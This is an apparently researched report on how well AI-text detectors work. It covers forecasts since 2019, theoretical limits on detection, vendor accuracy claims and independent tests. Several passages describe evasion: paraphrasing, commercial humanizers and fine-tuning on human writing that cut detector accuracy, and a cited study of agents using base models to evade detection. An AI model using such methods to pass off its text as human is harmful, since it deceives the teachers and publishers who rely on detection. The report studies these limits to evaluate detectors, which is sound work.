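There was no such rise on technical questions, where the answers mix prose with code. Each comparison used only 100 human and 100 AI texts. Training also made the answers much longer, and both detectors do better on long texts, so part of the improvement on instructions may come from length. The trained model's wording was also more repetitive, which fits the idea of habits.

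Linguists have counted some of these habits. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), one study found that chat-trained models used present participial clauses (such as "leaving readers unsure") two to five times as often as people do. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base model came closest overall to the range of human style in English. The habits vary with the developer's methods, and training can remove a habit as well as add one. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used a few em dashes, while the chat version used none.

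OpenAI's forecast still seems to hold for base models, which lack this training. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) found that Pangram flagged fewer texts from larger base models than from smaller ones, although it tested only 30 texts per model.

Experiments support the claim that chat training makes text easier to detect, at least for small open models. Chat training may also explain the results for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but this is still a conjecture because outside researchers cannot test those models without it.

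Habits could also explain why imitation works only some of the time. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, but each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster. Further training on human writing seems to remove more of the traces than a prompt does. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that GPTZero did well on social media posts from standard models, but no better than guessing once the models had trained on people's posts. OpenAI saw a smaller drop in 2019, when further training a model on Amazon reviews cut the accuracy of one of its detectors to 76%.

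### Detectors train on newer models

Detectors also change. The best direct evidence that this matters is still OpenAI's 2019 experiment, in which training a detector on text from the largest GPT-2 model raised accuracy in detecting that model's text from 79.3% to 96.0%. OpenAI's announcement mentioned this remedy in the sentence before its forecast.

Later studies are consistent with this but don't isolate the cause. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that newer generators were no harder to detect than older ones, and one of its detectors did better on the newer ones. It says this is probably because the training data contained plenty of text from recent commercial models and little from small older ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that commercial detectors' results were stable across AI models.

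General chatbots used as detectors lack such training. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested how well three generations of chat models could detect one another's writing. The middle generation was about 62% accurate on text from its own and the previous generation, but 58% accurate on text from the newest. The newest models were much more accurate than the oldest, but they too did worst on the newest text. OpenAI's forecast was right for this kind of detector, though the effect is small.

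A detector may not need examples from every new model. Emi and Spero tested Pangram on seven open models that were not in its training data, and it detected at least 99.6% of the text from each, at a false positive rate of 1%. Perhaps chatbots from different companies write similarly enough that a detector trained on some also works on others. Nobody has run old and new versions of a commercial detector on Epoch AI's passages, so it is unknown how much of the 2026 result comes from retraining.

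### Difficult human examples reduce false accusations

A detector that gets better at recognising human text can catch more AI text at the same false positive rate, because its maker can lower the threshold. Emi and Spero describe how they trained Pangram to do this.

They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each one they used in training, a language model wrote a "mirror", an AI text on the same topic and of about the same length. Because each pair shares a topic, the detector has to learn differences in the writing and can't rely on some subjects being more common in AI text. Some mirrors start from an excerpt of the human original, which brings the model's style closer to the author's and makes the pair harder to tell apart.

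With pairs added at random, accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each type of writing and did not pass 98% even with a million examples in total. Emi and Spero think this is because most pairs are so easy that the network learns nothing from them. They therefore used a method called hard negative mining. They ran the half-trained detector over the rest of the human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged as AI. They had a language model write mirrors of these, added both to the training set, retrained the detector, and repeated the process until it stopped helping. The false positive rate on human documents kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

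That is a direct before-and-after test, but the company ran it on its own product. Pangram's false positives were also rare in independent tests. It flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, and a later version flagged almost none of the old web pages that Visokay and colleagues checked. Neither result shows that the mining was responsible. GPTZero also flagged none of the 495 passages. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies, while Xu, Zhong and colleagues describe it as a trained neural classifier like Pangram.

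### Grading the forecasts

The grades for unedited text are based mostly on English passages of a few hundred words. OpenAI's size forecast appears twice because it can naturally be read in two ways.

| Forecast | Unedited text | Style imitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2019): detection will be a long-term challenge | Failed | Held |
| OpenAI (2019): larger models will be harder for the best detectors of their day | Failed | Cannot be scored |
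| OpenAI (2019): larger models will be harder for a detector that has not trained on their text | Held under stated conditions | Cannot be scored |
| Solaiman and colleagues (2019): people will find AI text harder to recognise | Failed for experienced readers | Cannot be scored |
| Zellers and colleagues (2019): a strong generator is the best detector of its own text | Held under stated conditions | Cannot be scored |
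| Emi and Spero (2024): Pangram will keep its performance as models improve | Held | Cannot be scored |
| Emi and Spero (2024): no other detector will | Failed | Cannot be scored |

OpenAI set no deadline for its forecast, so whether it held depends on when it is judged. In 2023 the best detectors seemed to be falling behind larger models, and there was good reason to say the forecast had held. By June 2026, however, Pangram made no errors on the 495 human passages and 297 plain AI passages in Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI did not compare models by size, so the developers' newest models stand in for larger ones here.

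The interpretation about untrained detectors holds for base models, for general chatbots acting as judges, and within the GPT-2 family. It doesn't hold for Pangram, which did well on text from chat models it wasn't trained on.

A panel of human readers made one error in 300 articles, so the task cannot have become much harder for them. People with no experience of AI writing performed close to chance in both 2019 and 2025, so their results show no trend.

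The claim about Grover holds for a detector built from the generator and trained on thousands of its articles, but not for a chatbot that is simply asked to identify its own model's writing. When Russell and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to pick out articles by o1-pro, a version of the same model, it caught 40% of them, while Pangram caught them all.

Detecting imitation is still a challenge, since each of the three products missed at least a tenth of it. Epoch AI tested only one generation of models, so its results don't show whether detection gets harder as models improve. Scoring the forecast fairly would require giving the same imitation prompts to older and weaker models and running the same detectors on the output.

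## The 2023 argument that reliable text detection is impossible

In March 2023, when the best detectors seemed to be falling behind larger models, five computer scientists at the University of Maryland released *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). They proved a limit on how well any detector can do, and predicted that better models would lower it until detection was little better than guessing. The proof is correct, but the prediction has so far failed for text from an ordinary prompt. However, they also found that machine paraphrasing badly weakened the detectors of 2023, a problem that later detectors have only partly overcome.

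### A ceiling on every detector

The limit depends on how much human and AI writing overlap, which can be measured by total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, for any group of possible texts, between the probability that an AI model's text belongs to the group and the probability that a person's does. For example, if 70% of AI texts and 20% of human texts contain at least one phrase from a certain list, TV is at least 0.5. TV is 0 if people and the model write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

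A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a group of texts, namely the ones it flags. The gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate cannot exceed the largest difference for any group, so:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The rest of the proof is geometry. On a plot of the detection rate against the false positive rate, every detector's curve must stay on or below a line that starts at a height of TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 100%. The line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the whole square gives a ceiling on AUROC:

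AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Schnell gives a related formula, (1 − TV)/2, for the smallest average error any detector can achieve when human and AI texts are equally common.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |

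No amount of training data or computing power can lift a detector above these figures. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that for any distribution of human writing, there is some distribution of AI writing for which the best possible detector reaches the AUROC limit, but for some other pairs of distributions it falls short.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who developed a well-known text watermark, objected that computers do not make truly random choices. A model picks its words with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so it can produce only a limited collection of texts, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of them. TV would then be almost 1, and the ceiling would barely limit detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector without the seed could not practically recognise those texts. They proved that the ceiling still applies, with a negligible correction,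 to any detector that runs in a reasonable amount of time.

### The forecast attached to the theorem

The theorem holds for any value of TV, so showing that detection is hard also requires the claim that TV is small or soon will be. The paper's first version stated as fact that the distance "diminishes as language models become more sophisticated". It concluded that against a sufficiently advanced model, even the best detector "performs only marginally better than a random classifier".

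A later version of the paper is more cautious, stating the prediction as more advanced models "can potentially lead to smaller TV distances" and presenting the theorem as a way to study how hard detection is. Part of the forecast now concerns adversaries who train a model to mimic particular people. By the time a journal published the paper in 2025, its title had gained the subtitle "Stress testing AI text detectors under various attacks".

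Sadasivan and colleagues also estimated TV for the four sizes of GPT-2. They trained a separate classifier for each size, on passages of 25 to 100 tokens, and subtracted its false positive rate from its detection rate. The estimates fell as the models grew. But a classifier can only establish a minimum for TV, so the decline could also mean that the classifiers for larger models were further from the best possible ones.

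The press reported the stronger claim. TechSpot wrote that the problem was "destined to be left unsolved". The 2023 column *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers*, reposted by the university research institute TRAILS, quoted Soheil Feizi, one of the paper's authors. He proposed that a detector used on students should wrongly flag no more than 0.01% of human texts. "At this point, it's impossible," he said, and he predicted that better models would make it even harder.

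Any detector can meet that standard by flagging almost nothing, so the forecast is worth testing only on detectors that still catch most AI text. Visokay and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.01% for Pangram 4 on old web pages, although the true rate could be as high as about 0.04%. An earlier version of Pangram caught every plain AI passage in Epoch AI's test. On web pages, then, detectors have moved closer to the standard rather than further from it. However, Feizi wanted a test on real student essays, with separate results for each subgroup of students, and we can't judge the forecast for that use from these figures.

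### How more text raises the ceiling

A month after the first version appeared, another group at Maryland replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023). They accepted the theorem but pointed out that a checker often has more than one text to examine. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts, which together can provide strong evidence even if each one is weak evidence.

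An invented example shows how quickly. Suppose that 55% of a bot's posts have some trait, that 45% of human posts have it, and that the posts do not differ in any other way. TV for a single post is 0.1. With more posts the checker can count how many have the trait, and TV between the two sets of possible counts is larger:

| Independent posts | TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
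|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 69% |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.997 | 93% |

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, provided that it is not zero to begin with. They put the number of samples needed on the order of

1/TV² × log(1 / (1 − target AUROC))

so if a better model halves the TV of a single sample, the checker needs about four times as many. They concluded that detection is nearly always feasible with enough samples.

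This depends on the samples being independent. An account that posts the same message 300 times gives the checker no more evidence than one post. The sentences of an essay share a topic and an author, so each new one adds less evidence than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore proved a second version for dependent text. They assume that a document divides into independent groups of sentences, such as passages on different topics, and that dependence within a group follows a simple formula. The detector needs more text as the dependence gets stronger and the groups get larger.

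Both versions also assume that every sample comes from the same source, which is not true of an account whose owner writes some posts and generates others. The results describe an ideal detector that uses the exact probabilities that a person and the model would write each text. Real detectors have to estimate these probabilities from examples.

In their experiments with generators including GPT-3.5, the AUROC of several existing detectors rose from around 0.5 on short passages to around 0.9 on long ones. Their other results are harder to interpret. When a simple classifier judged pairs of texts from the same source instead of single texts, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If its scores were normally distributed, a second independent text would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

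Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, since one describes what happens as human and AI writing become more alike and the other describes what a checker can do with any difference that remains. Schnell adds that more text never makes the best possible detector worse, but that its errors are guaranteed to fall towards zero only under further assumptions about the text. Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion depends on the checker having plenty of reasonably independent text from a single source. How much text is available depends on the application, as Ghosal and colleagues note, and a teacher usually has only one essay to check.

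### Working backwards from a detector's results

Nobody can calculate TV for real writing, because nobody knows the probability of every possible text. But the theorem's first inequality also works in reverse:

TV ≥ detection rate − false positive rate

Any detector that does well on a fair test therefore proves that the two kinds of writing are far apart. Epoch AI's results for Pangram give these minimum values, taking the measured rates at face value:

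| AI passages compared with human ones | Flagged | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 297 of 297 | 1.00 |
| Style imitation | 267 of 297 | 0.90 |
| Style imitation, counting "Mixed" as a flag | 279 of 297 | 0.94 |
| Style imitation, scientific writing only | 74 of 99 | 0.75 |
| Style imitation, scientific writing by Gemini only | 17 of 33 | 0.52 |

The third row is a fair use of the inequality because Pangram did not label any human passage "Mixed". A detector's results give only a minimum for TV, since a better detector might catch the passages that Pangram missed. The low values at the bottom therefore do not show that Gemini's imitations overlap heavily with real scientific prose.

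Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1% and the false positive rate about 0.6%, so a cautious minimum for plain text is 0.98. For imitation, it is about 0.85. Each author supplied five of the human passages, so those passages are not fully independent. If an author's passages tend to be flagged or cleared together, the effective sample size is closer to 99 than to 495, and the false positive rate could be as high as 3%.

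Even with these allowances, the forecast about TV was wrong for plainly prompted text. The models of mid-2026 were far more capable than those of early 2023, but their plainly prompted text was still almost completely separable from human writing at 500 words. The forecast assumed that a better model's output would be closer to the distribution of human text, whereas chat training seems to move it further away. The claim about a "sufficiently advanced" model cannot be scored because it specifies neither a date nor a level of ability.

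The values apply only to passages of about 500 words. A longer text that contains such a passage gives a detector at least as much evidence, but a 50-word message gives less, so TV could be far lower at that length.

They also come from a pool of 99 well-known writers. TV between an author's passages and the imitations of that author averages at least 0.90, but it could be much lower for a few authors. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing or of AI writing. A novelist, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist working in a second language all write differently, and a model's output changes with its version and its prompt. A detector for general use has to work for every plausible combination of writer type and AI text type, and good results on one combination are little evidence about untested ones.

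A detector can wrongly flag most of a small group's writing with little effect on its overall false positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 98% of AI text, and the total variation distance (TV) between that text and the group's writing is 0.2. The theorem implies that the detector must wrongly flag at least 78% of what the group writes. If the group makes up 1% of all writers, this adds less than one percentage point to the overall false positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues likewise concluded in 2023 that if a model's writing resembles that of certain people, a detector must either wrongly flag those people's writing or miss much of the model's text.

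### What machine paraphrase did to detectors

The theorem got most of the attention, but the paper's experiments gave better reasons to doubt the detectors of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of news articles, paraphrased its text with software, and ran existing detectors on the result. Paraphrasing lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's largest 2019 detector caught all of the original text but only about 80% of the paraphrased text, and 60% when the person paraphrasing could also consult the detector.

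The later version reports that repeated paraphrasing weakened watermarks and cut the accuracy of the log-searching defence proposed by Krishna and colleagues from 100% to below 60%. The paraphrasing also made the text somewhat worse. In a study based on 20 passages, human raters gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar or general quality, but only 70% for keeping the original content.

The claim that paraphrase made detection unreliable held for the detectors of 2023. Their drop in performance does not show how far the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text fell, because paraphrase can either move AI text closer to human writing or only remove the traces that one detector relies on. In the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues, paraphrase lowered the detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer passages, which suggests that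 some difference between AI and human text remained.

Later detectors recovered part of the loss. The two strongest detectors in Perrone and Romano's 2026 benchmark still flagged about four-fifths of the AI text that a model had reworded. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces results for AI text altered to look human. GPTZero caught 35% of it, the standard version of Pangram caught 73%, and a version of Pangram built for such text caught 94%. If the two versions of Pangram had the same false positive rate, most of the text the standard version missed was still distinguishable from human writing. The post's table does not give false positive rates, so this is weak evidence.

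Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, study whether enough rewriting could remove the difference altogether. They model rewriting as a random walk among all the acceptable ways to express the same content, and prove that the distribution of the rewritten text approaches a fixed target exponentially fast, whatever the starting text. They set the target using samples of human writing, and the error from this step shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Under these conditions, TV between the rewritten text and human writing goes to zero, so by Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem no detector could do better than chance on a single text. Giving the detector more texts would not help either, because Chakraborty and colleagues' result requires some difference to remain.

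The conclusion depends heavily on how Ponde and colleagues describe human writing. For their main result, they explicitly assume that a single number, the same for every topic, describes how people choose among the acceptable versions of a text. They also analyse a version without this assumption, in which a program learns from human examples how to rewrite text. Strict requirements on quality and meaning can slow the process down. The model also fixes the number and order of sentences, so this kind of rewriting would not remove any difference in how chatbots and people organise their material.

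## Checking the accuracy that detector companies advertise

Whatever the theoretical limits, a university or publisher choosing a detector has to go by published figures, and the first ones it sees usually come from the seller. Four checks, in this order, help a buyer decide how far to trust them:

1. Find the exact figure, its date and the texts that the company tested.
2. Ask which error is missing. "Accuracy on AI text", for example, is only a detection rate, and a buyer also needs the false positive rate.
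3. Look for an outside test on other texts.
4. Calculate how many flags would be right at a realistic base rate.

### OpenAI's 2023 classifier

OpenAI released a free text classifier on 31 January 2023. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the program flagged 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI warned people not to use it as their main evidence. It described the classifier as very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and much worse in languages other than English. It also said the classifier could be extremely confident in a wrong answer about text unlike its training data.

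The classifier's score depended heavily on the test set. The Decoder reported an AUROC of 0.97 on OpenAI's validation set but 0.66 on the challenge set. A company could have advertised only the higher figure to impress buyers.

OpenAI's classifier missed most of the AI text in an outside test by Krishna and colleagues, which supported the company's caution about the tool. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", which had been clear from the company's own figures since the launch.

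### Turnitin's false positive rate

Turnitin (2023), whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, announced in February that its new AI detector identified 97% of ChatGPT and GPT-3 writing "in its lab". The company said the false positive rate was below 1 in 100. The detector went live in April at more than 10,700 institutions.

At the launch, the company also said that it flags text only when it is "98 percent sure" (eSchool News, *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions*, 2023). A reader could easily take this to mean that 98% of flags are right, which would require a false positive rate of about 0.2% if a tenth of papers are AI-made and the detector catches 97% of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 92% of flags would be right.

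Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin said real-world use was giving different results from its lab. It had run the detector on 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT and found that false positives were more common when the detector marked less than 20% of a document as AI writing. The company then limited its claim of a false positive rate under 1% to documents that score above 20%. It also added a warning to lower scores, raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, and changed how it treats the first and last sentences of a document, where errors were frequent.

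The same update introduced a second figure, a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%. Chechitelli explains in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* that this means a highlighted sentence has a 4% chance of being human-written. That is the share of flags that are wrong, not a false positive rate, so it depends on how much of the text is AI-written. The 4% applies to the mix of papers Turnitin tested, and it would be higher in a class where few students use AI.

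Turnitin still claims a false positive rate of under 1%. It says it checks each new version on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT, and it no longer shows scores between 1% and 19%. It accepts missing some AI writing to keep false positives down, so a document it marks as 50% AI could be as much as 65% AI. Its answer to customers who ask about accuracy doesn't include an overall detection rate. The newest models it lists as detectable date from March 2026.

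Turnitin's claim does poorly on the third check. Its test on 700,000 old papers was large enough to measure a false positive rate precisely, but the company chose the papers and ran the test itself. None of the outside tests described below included Turnitin's detector.

### How universities responded

Several universities did the fourth check themselves, using Turnitin's own figure of a 1% false positive rate. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), Vanderbilt University calculated that this rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it submitted to Turnitin in 2022. It also objected that Turnitin had switched the tool on with less than 24 hours' notice and had not explained how it worked. Montclair State University also disabled the detector in November 2023, after similar decisions at Michigan State, Northwestern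 and the University of Texas at Austin, according to its *Automatic Detection of AI Writing*.

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In the memo *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) counted 148,547 assessments that went through Turnitin in autumn 2024 and estimated that a 1% error rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. Davis also reports that a third of the university's hearings about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible". Those cases failed because the instructor had submitted a detector's result with no other evidence, and some of the students may have used AI, so this share is not an error rate for the detector.

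These estimates show that even a small error rate affects many students, but they cover only the wrong flags. Turnitin's data from spring 2023 allow a rough comparison with correct flags. Of 38.5 million submissions, 9.6%, or about 3.7 million, scored above 20%. A false positive rate of 1% would account for at most 385,000 of these, or roughly one flag in ten. The share is smaller if the true rate is well below 1%, as Turnitin's wording allows.

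Universities also give reasons other than accuracy for dropping Turnitin or its detector, so the number that have done so is poor evidence of how often the detector is wrong. University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) called detectors unreliable, but the studies it cited were from 2023 and 2024 and can't show how well the detectors of 2025 worked. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, found that some South African universities had stopped using detectors and that many others refused to treat a flag as conclusive. In Britain, Southampton, Newcastle and Westminster have decided to leave Turnitin altogether. According to Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, Southampton and Newcastle objected mainly to the possible use of student work for AI purposes. Westminster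 cited false positives, as well as the falling value of the plagiarism checker and the confusion of running several submission systems.

### The Workado case

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, over its claim that its detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a text was human or AI-generated. That claim would have failed the first check. Workado marketed the detector mainly to marketers and other writers, and for about a year charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

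According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built the model behind its detector. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online with their test results. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% accuracy figure came from their test on academic text. Workado told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia and that it worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, but it had not tested any of these claims.

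The students had also tested the model on a mix of non-academic human and AI text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught 53.2% of the AI texts. When the FTC announced the case, it described 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content and said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but 53% was the detection rate. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would have flagged half. The advertised accuracy was still far higher than paying customers could expect.

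Workado settled, and the final order bars it from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the case. The order also covers image and video detectors, and it requires Workado to publish a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The order binds only Workado, but its terms correspond to the first three checks.

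### An outside test of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai

The best-known independent companies advertise even higher figures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram 3.0, with near-zero false positives, and 99.76% average accuracy for GPTZero, with a false positive rate of 0.08%. Pangram's 99.98% is a detection rate, since it covers only AI text.

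Jabarian and Imas, two economists who declare no conflict of interest, tested both products and Originality.ai in 2025. For comparison, they also tested an openly available OpenAI detector from the GPT-2 era. Their human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote a counterpart of similar length.

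They tested every detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and again with the threshold that gave it its best results on each genre. The second method inflates every detector's results because it tunes the threshold on the test texts themselves. They also ran every AI passage through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to look human. In the table, each range runs from the best result to the worst across AI models and, in the last two columns, genres.

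| Detector | Human texts flagged, fixed threshold | AI texts missed, fixed threshold | AI texts missed, tuned threshold | AI texts missed after the humanizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.5–51% | 15–95% |

The old OpenAI detector missed almost no AI texts at the fixed threshold because it flagged nearly everything, including 95% of the human texts. Originality.ai flagged too few AI texts. It almost always ranked them above human ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every genre, but many scored below 0.5, so it missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. A buyer who read only the AUROC would not expect so many misses. With a better threshold, it missed few.

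The humanizer had little effect on Pangram but made GPTZero fail in about half of cases or more, depending on the genre and model. It also damaged some of the writing. In one example from Jabarian and Imas, it added a "recent court loss" to a story about a failed bill in the North Dakota senate. The results cover one humanizer at its default setting in 2025, and both humanizers and detectors have changed since.

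Very short texts were also harder to classify. About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words, and Originality.ai returned no score for some of these. Across all genres, Pangram missed about 2% of the AI texts and flagged about 1% of the human ones, while GPTZero missed about 9% and flagged about 2%. Some rates for single genres were much higher, such as GPTZero's 44% miss rate for short news items by Claude Opus 4, but there were apparently only nine such items.

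### Setting a limit on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas also suggest how an institution can choose a detector. The institution first sets the highest false positive rate it can accept, which they call a policy cap. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compares how much AI text each one misses. This avoids comparing raw scores, which mean different things in different products.

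| AI texts missed | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero did well elsewhere but jumped to 100% here because it had given 0.7% of the human passages a score as high as it gave most AI texts. No threshold could clear those passages and still catch the AI texts, so GPTZero could stay under a cap of 0.5% only by flagging nothing.

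They also tried a cap of 0.01%, at which Pangram missed 1–2% of AI texts. But 1,992 human passages are too few to test a cap of 1 in 10,000, because wrongly flagging even one of them gives a rate of 0.05%. Pangram wrongly flagged one at this setting.

### GPTZero's objection

GPTZero replied that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong number from its output. Its software returns several numbers for each document, and they used `average_generated_prob`, which GPTZero says averages its scores for individual sentences and is unsuitable for a verdict on the whole document. It recommends using `class_probabilities` or the label that users see on their screens.

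The company then ran the test again, using the labels:

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1 | 52 | 99.5% |
| Pangram | 1 | 85 | 99.1% |
| Originality.ai | 2 | 1,369 | 85.0% |

The objection is reasonable because most customers act on the label. It also probably explains the strange result under the policy cap, since the new run flagged only one human passage and the first flagged about 14. It matters much less for ordinary AI text, where the original results imply that GPTZero caught 98.6% of passages on average, compared with 99.3% in the new run.

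The new run doesn't show how much of this improvement comes from the field, because GPTZero also used a newer version of its detector, from December 2025. The company says it did not explicitly train on these texts, but by then they had been public for months. Its ranking of itself above Pangram depends on 33 texts out of 7,968, and on counting its own "mixed" and "lightly edited" labels as AI.

The figures for Originality.ai are inconsistent. GPTZero says that detector returned results for only 6,879 texts, but 1,369 misses at the stated detection rate of 81.3% would require about 7,300 AI texts alone. GPTZero did not publish new results for humanized text, so it has not addressed its worst result in the original study.

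### Results on other texts

RAID, a large public benchmark that Dugan and colleagues released in 2024, is a common source of texts for testing detectors. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of AI-generated pages among the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, including research abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles. Neither detector flagged any of them as AI-generated. RAID's AI texts come from older models, so the study generated new ones with recent models, and both detectors caught them all. With only 200 human texts, each detector's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

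*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first with an average score of 0.98, ahead of GPTZero at 0.91 and Originality.ai at 0.90. Originality.ai caught more AI text than it had to, but it also flagged more human writing. Epoch AI found the same tendency in June 2026, but in Jabarian and Imas's earlier test, Originality.ai missed a lot of AI text and flagged almost no human text. The company may have changed its detector or its default threshold between the tests. Whatever the reason, buyers can't assume that a detector still makes the same mix of errors it made a year ago.

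Laboratory tests use texts whose origin is known. Researchers don't know the origin of published articles, but they can still infer a minimum number of mistakes from how often two detectors disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118. If each article has one correct label, at least one of the detectors mislabelled at least 59 of the 1,000 articles (about 6%). In 108 of the disagreements, Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. Many published articles are probably part human and part AI, which makes a single correct label doubtful and may explain much of the disagreement.

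How detectors treat mixed writing also affects false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these human-written essays "AI". When the study also counted "mixed" labels and accepted GPTZero's less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" labels included. A company can therefore truthfully advertise the low rate for its "AI" label, even though a school that also acts on "mixed" labels will see the higher rate.

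### Writers working in a second language

The most widely cited evidence of unfairness is from early 2023. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays, but on average they wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were each flagged by at least one detector, according to Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

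The likely cause was simple vocabulary. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had more predictable wording than the others, and many detectors at the time used predictable wording as a sign of AI. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after it made them sound more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because the groups also differed in age, task and the source of their essays.

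The finding was right about those seven detectors, but it doesn't show how current ones behave. Turnitin says it includes second-language writers in its training data, but the University of Waterloo cited two studies from 2025 that found bias against students whose first language is not English.

A low overall false positive rate limits how large the bias against second-language writers can be. If a detector flags 0.1% of all human essays, and second-language writers wrote a tenth of those essays, it cannot have flagged more than 1% of theirs. A rate like the 61% found in 2023 would be obvious in any large sample with many such writers. A smaller gap could go unnoticed, so buyers have reason to ask for separate rates for each group.

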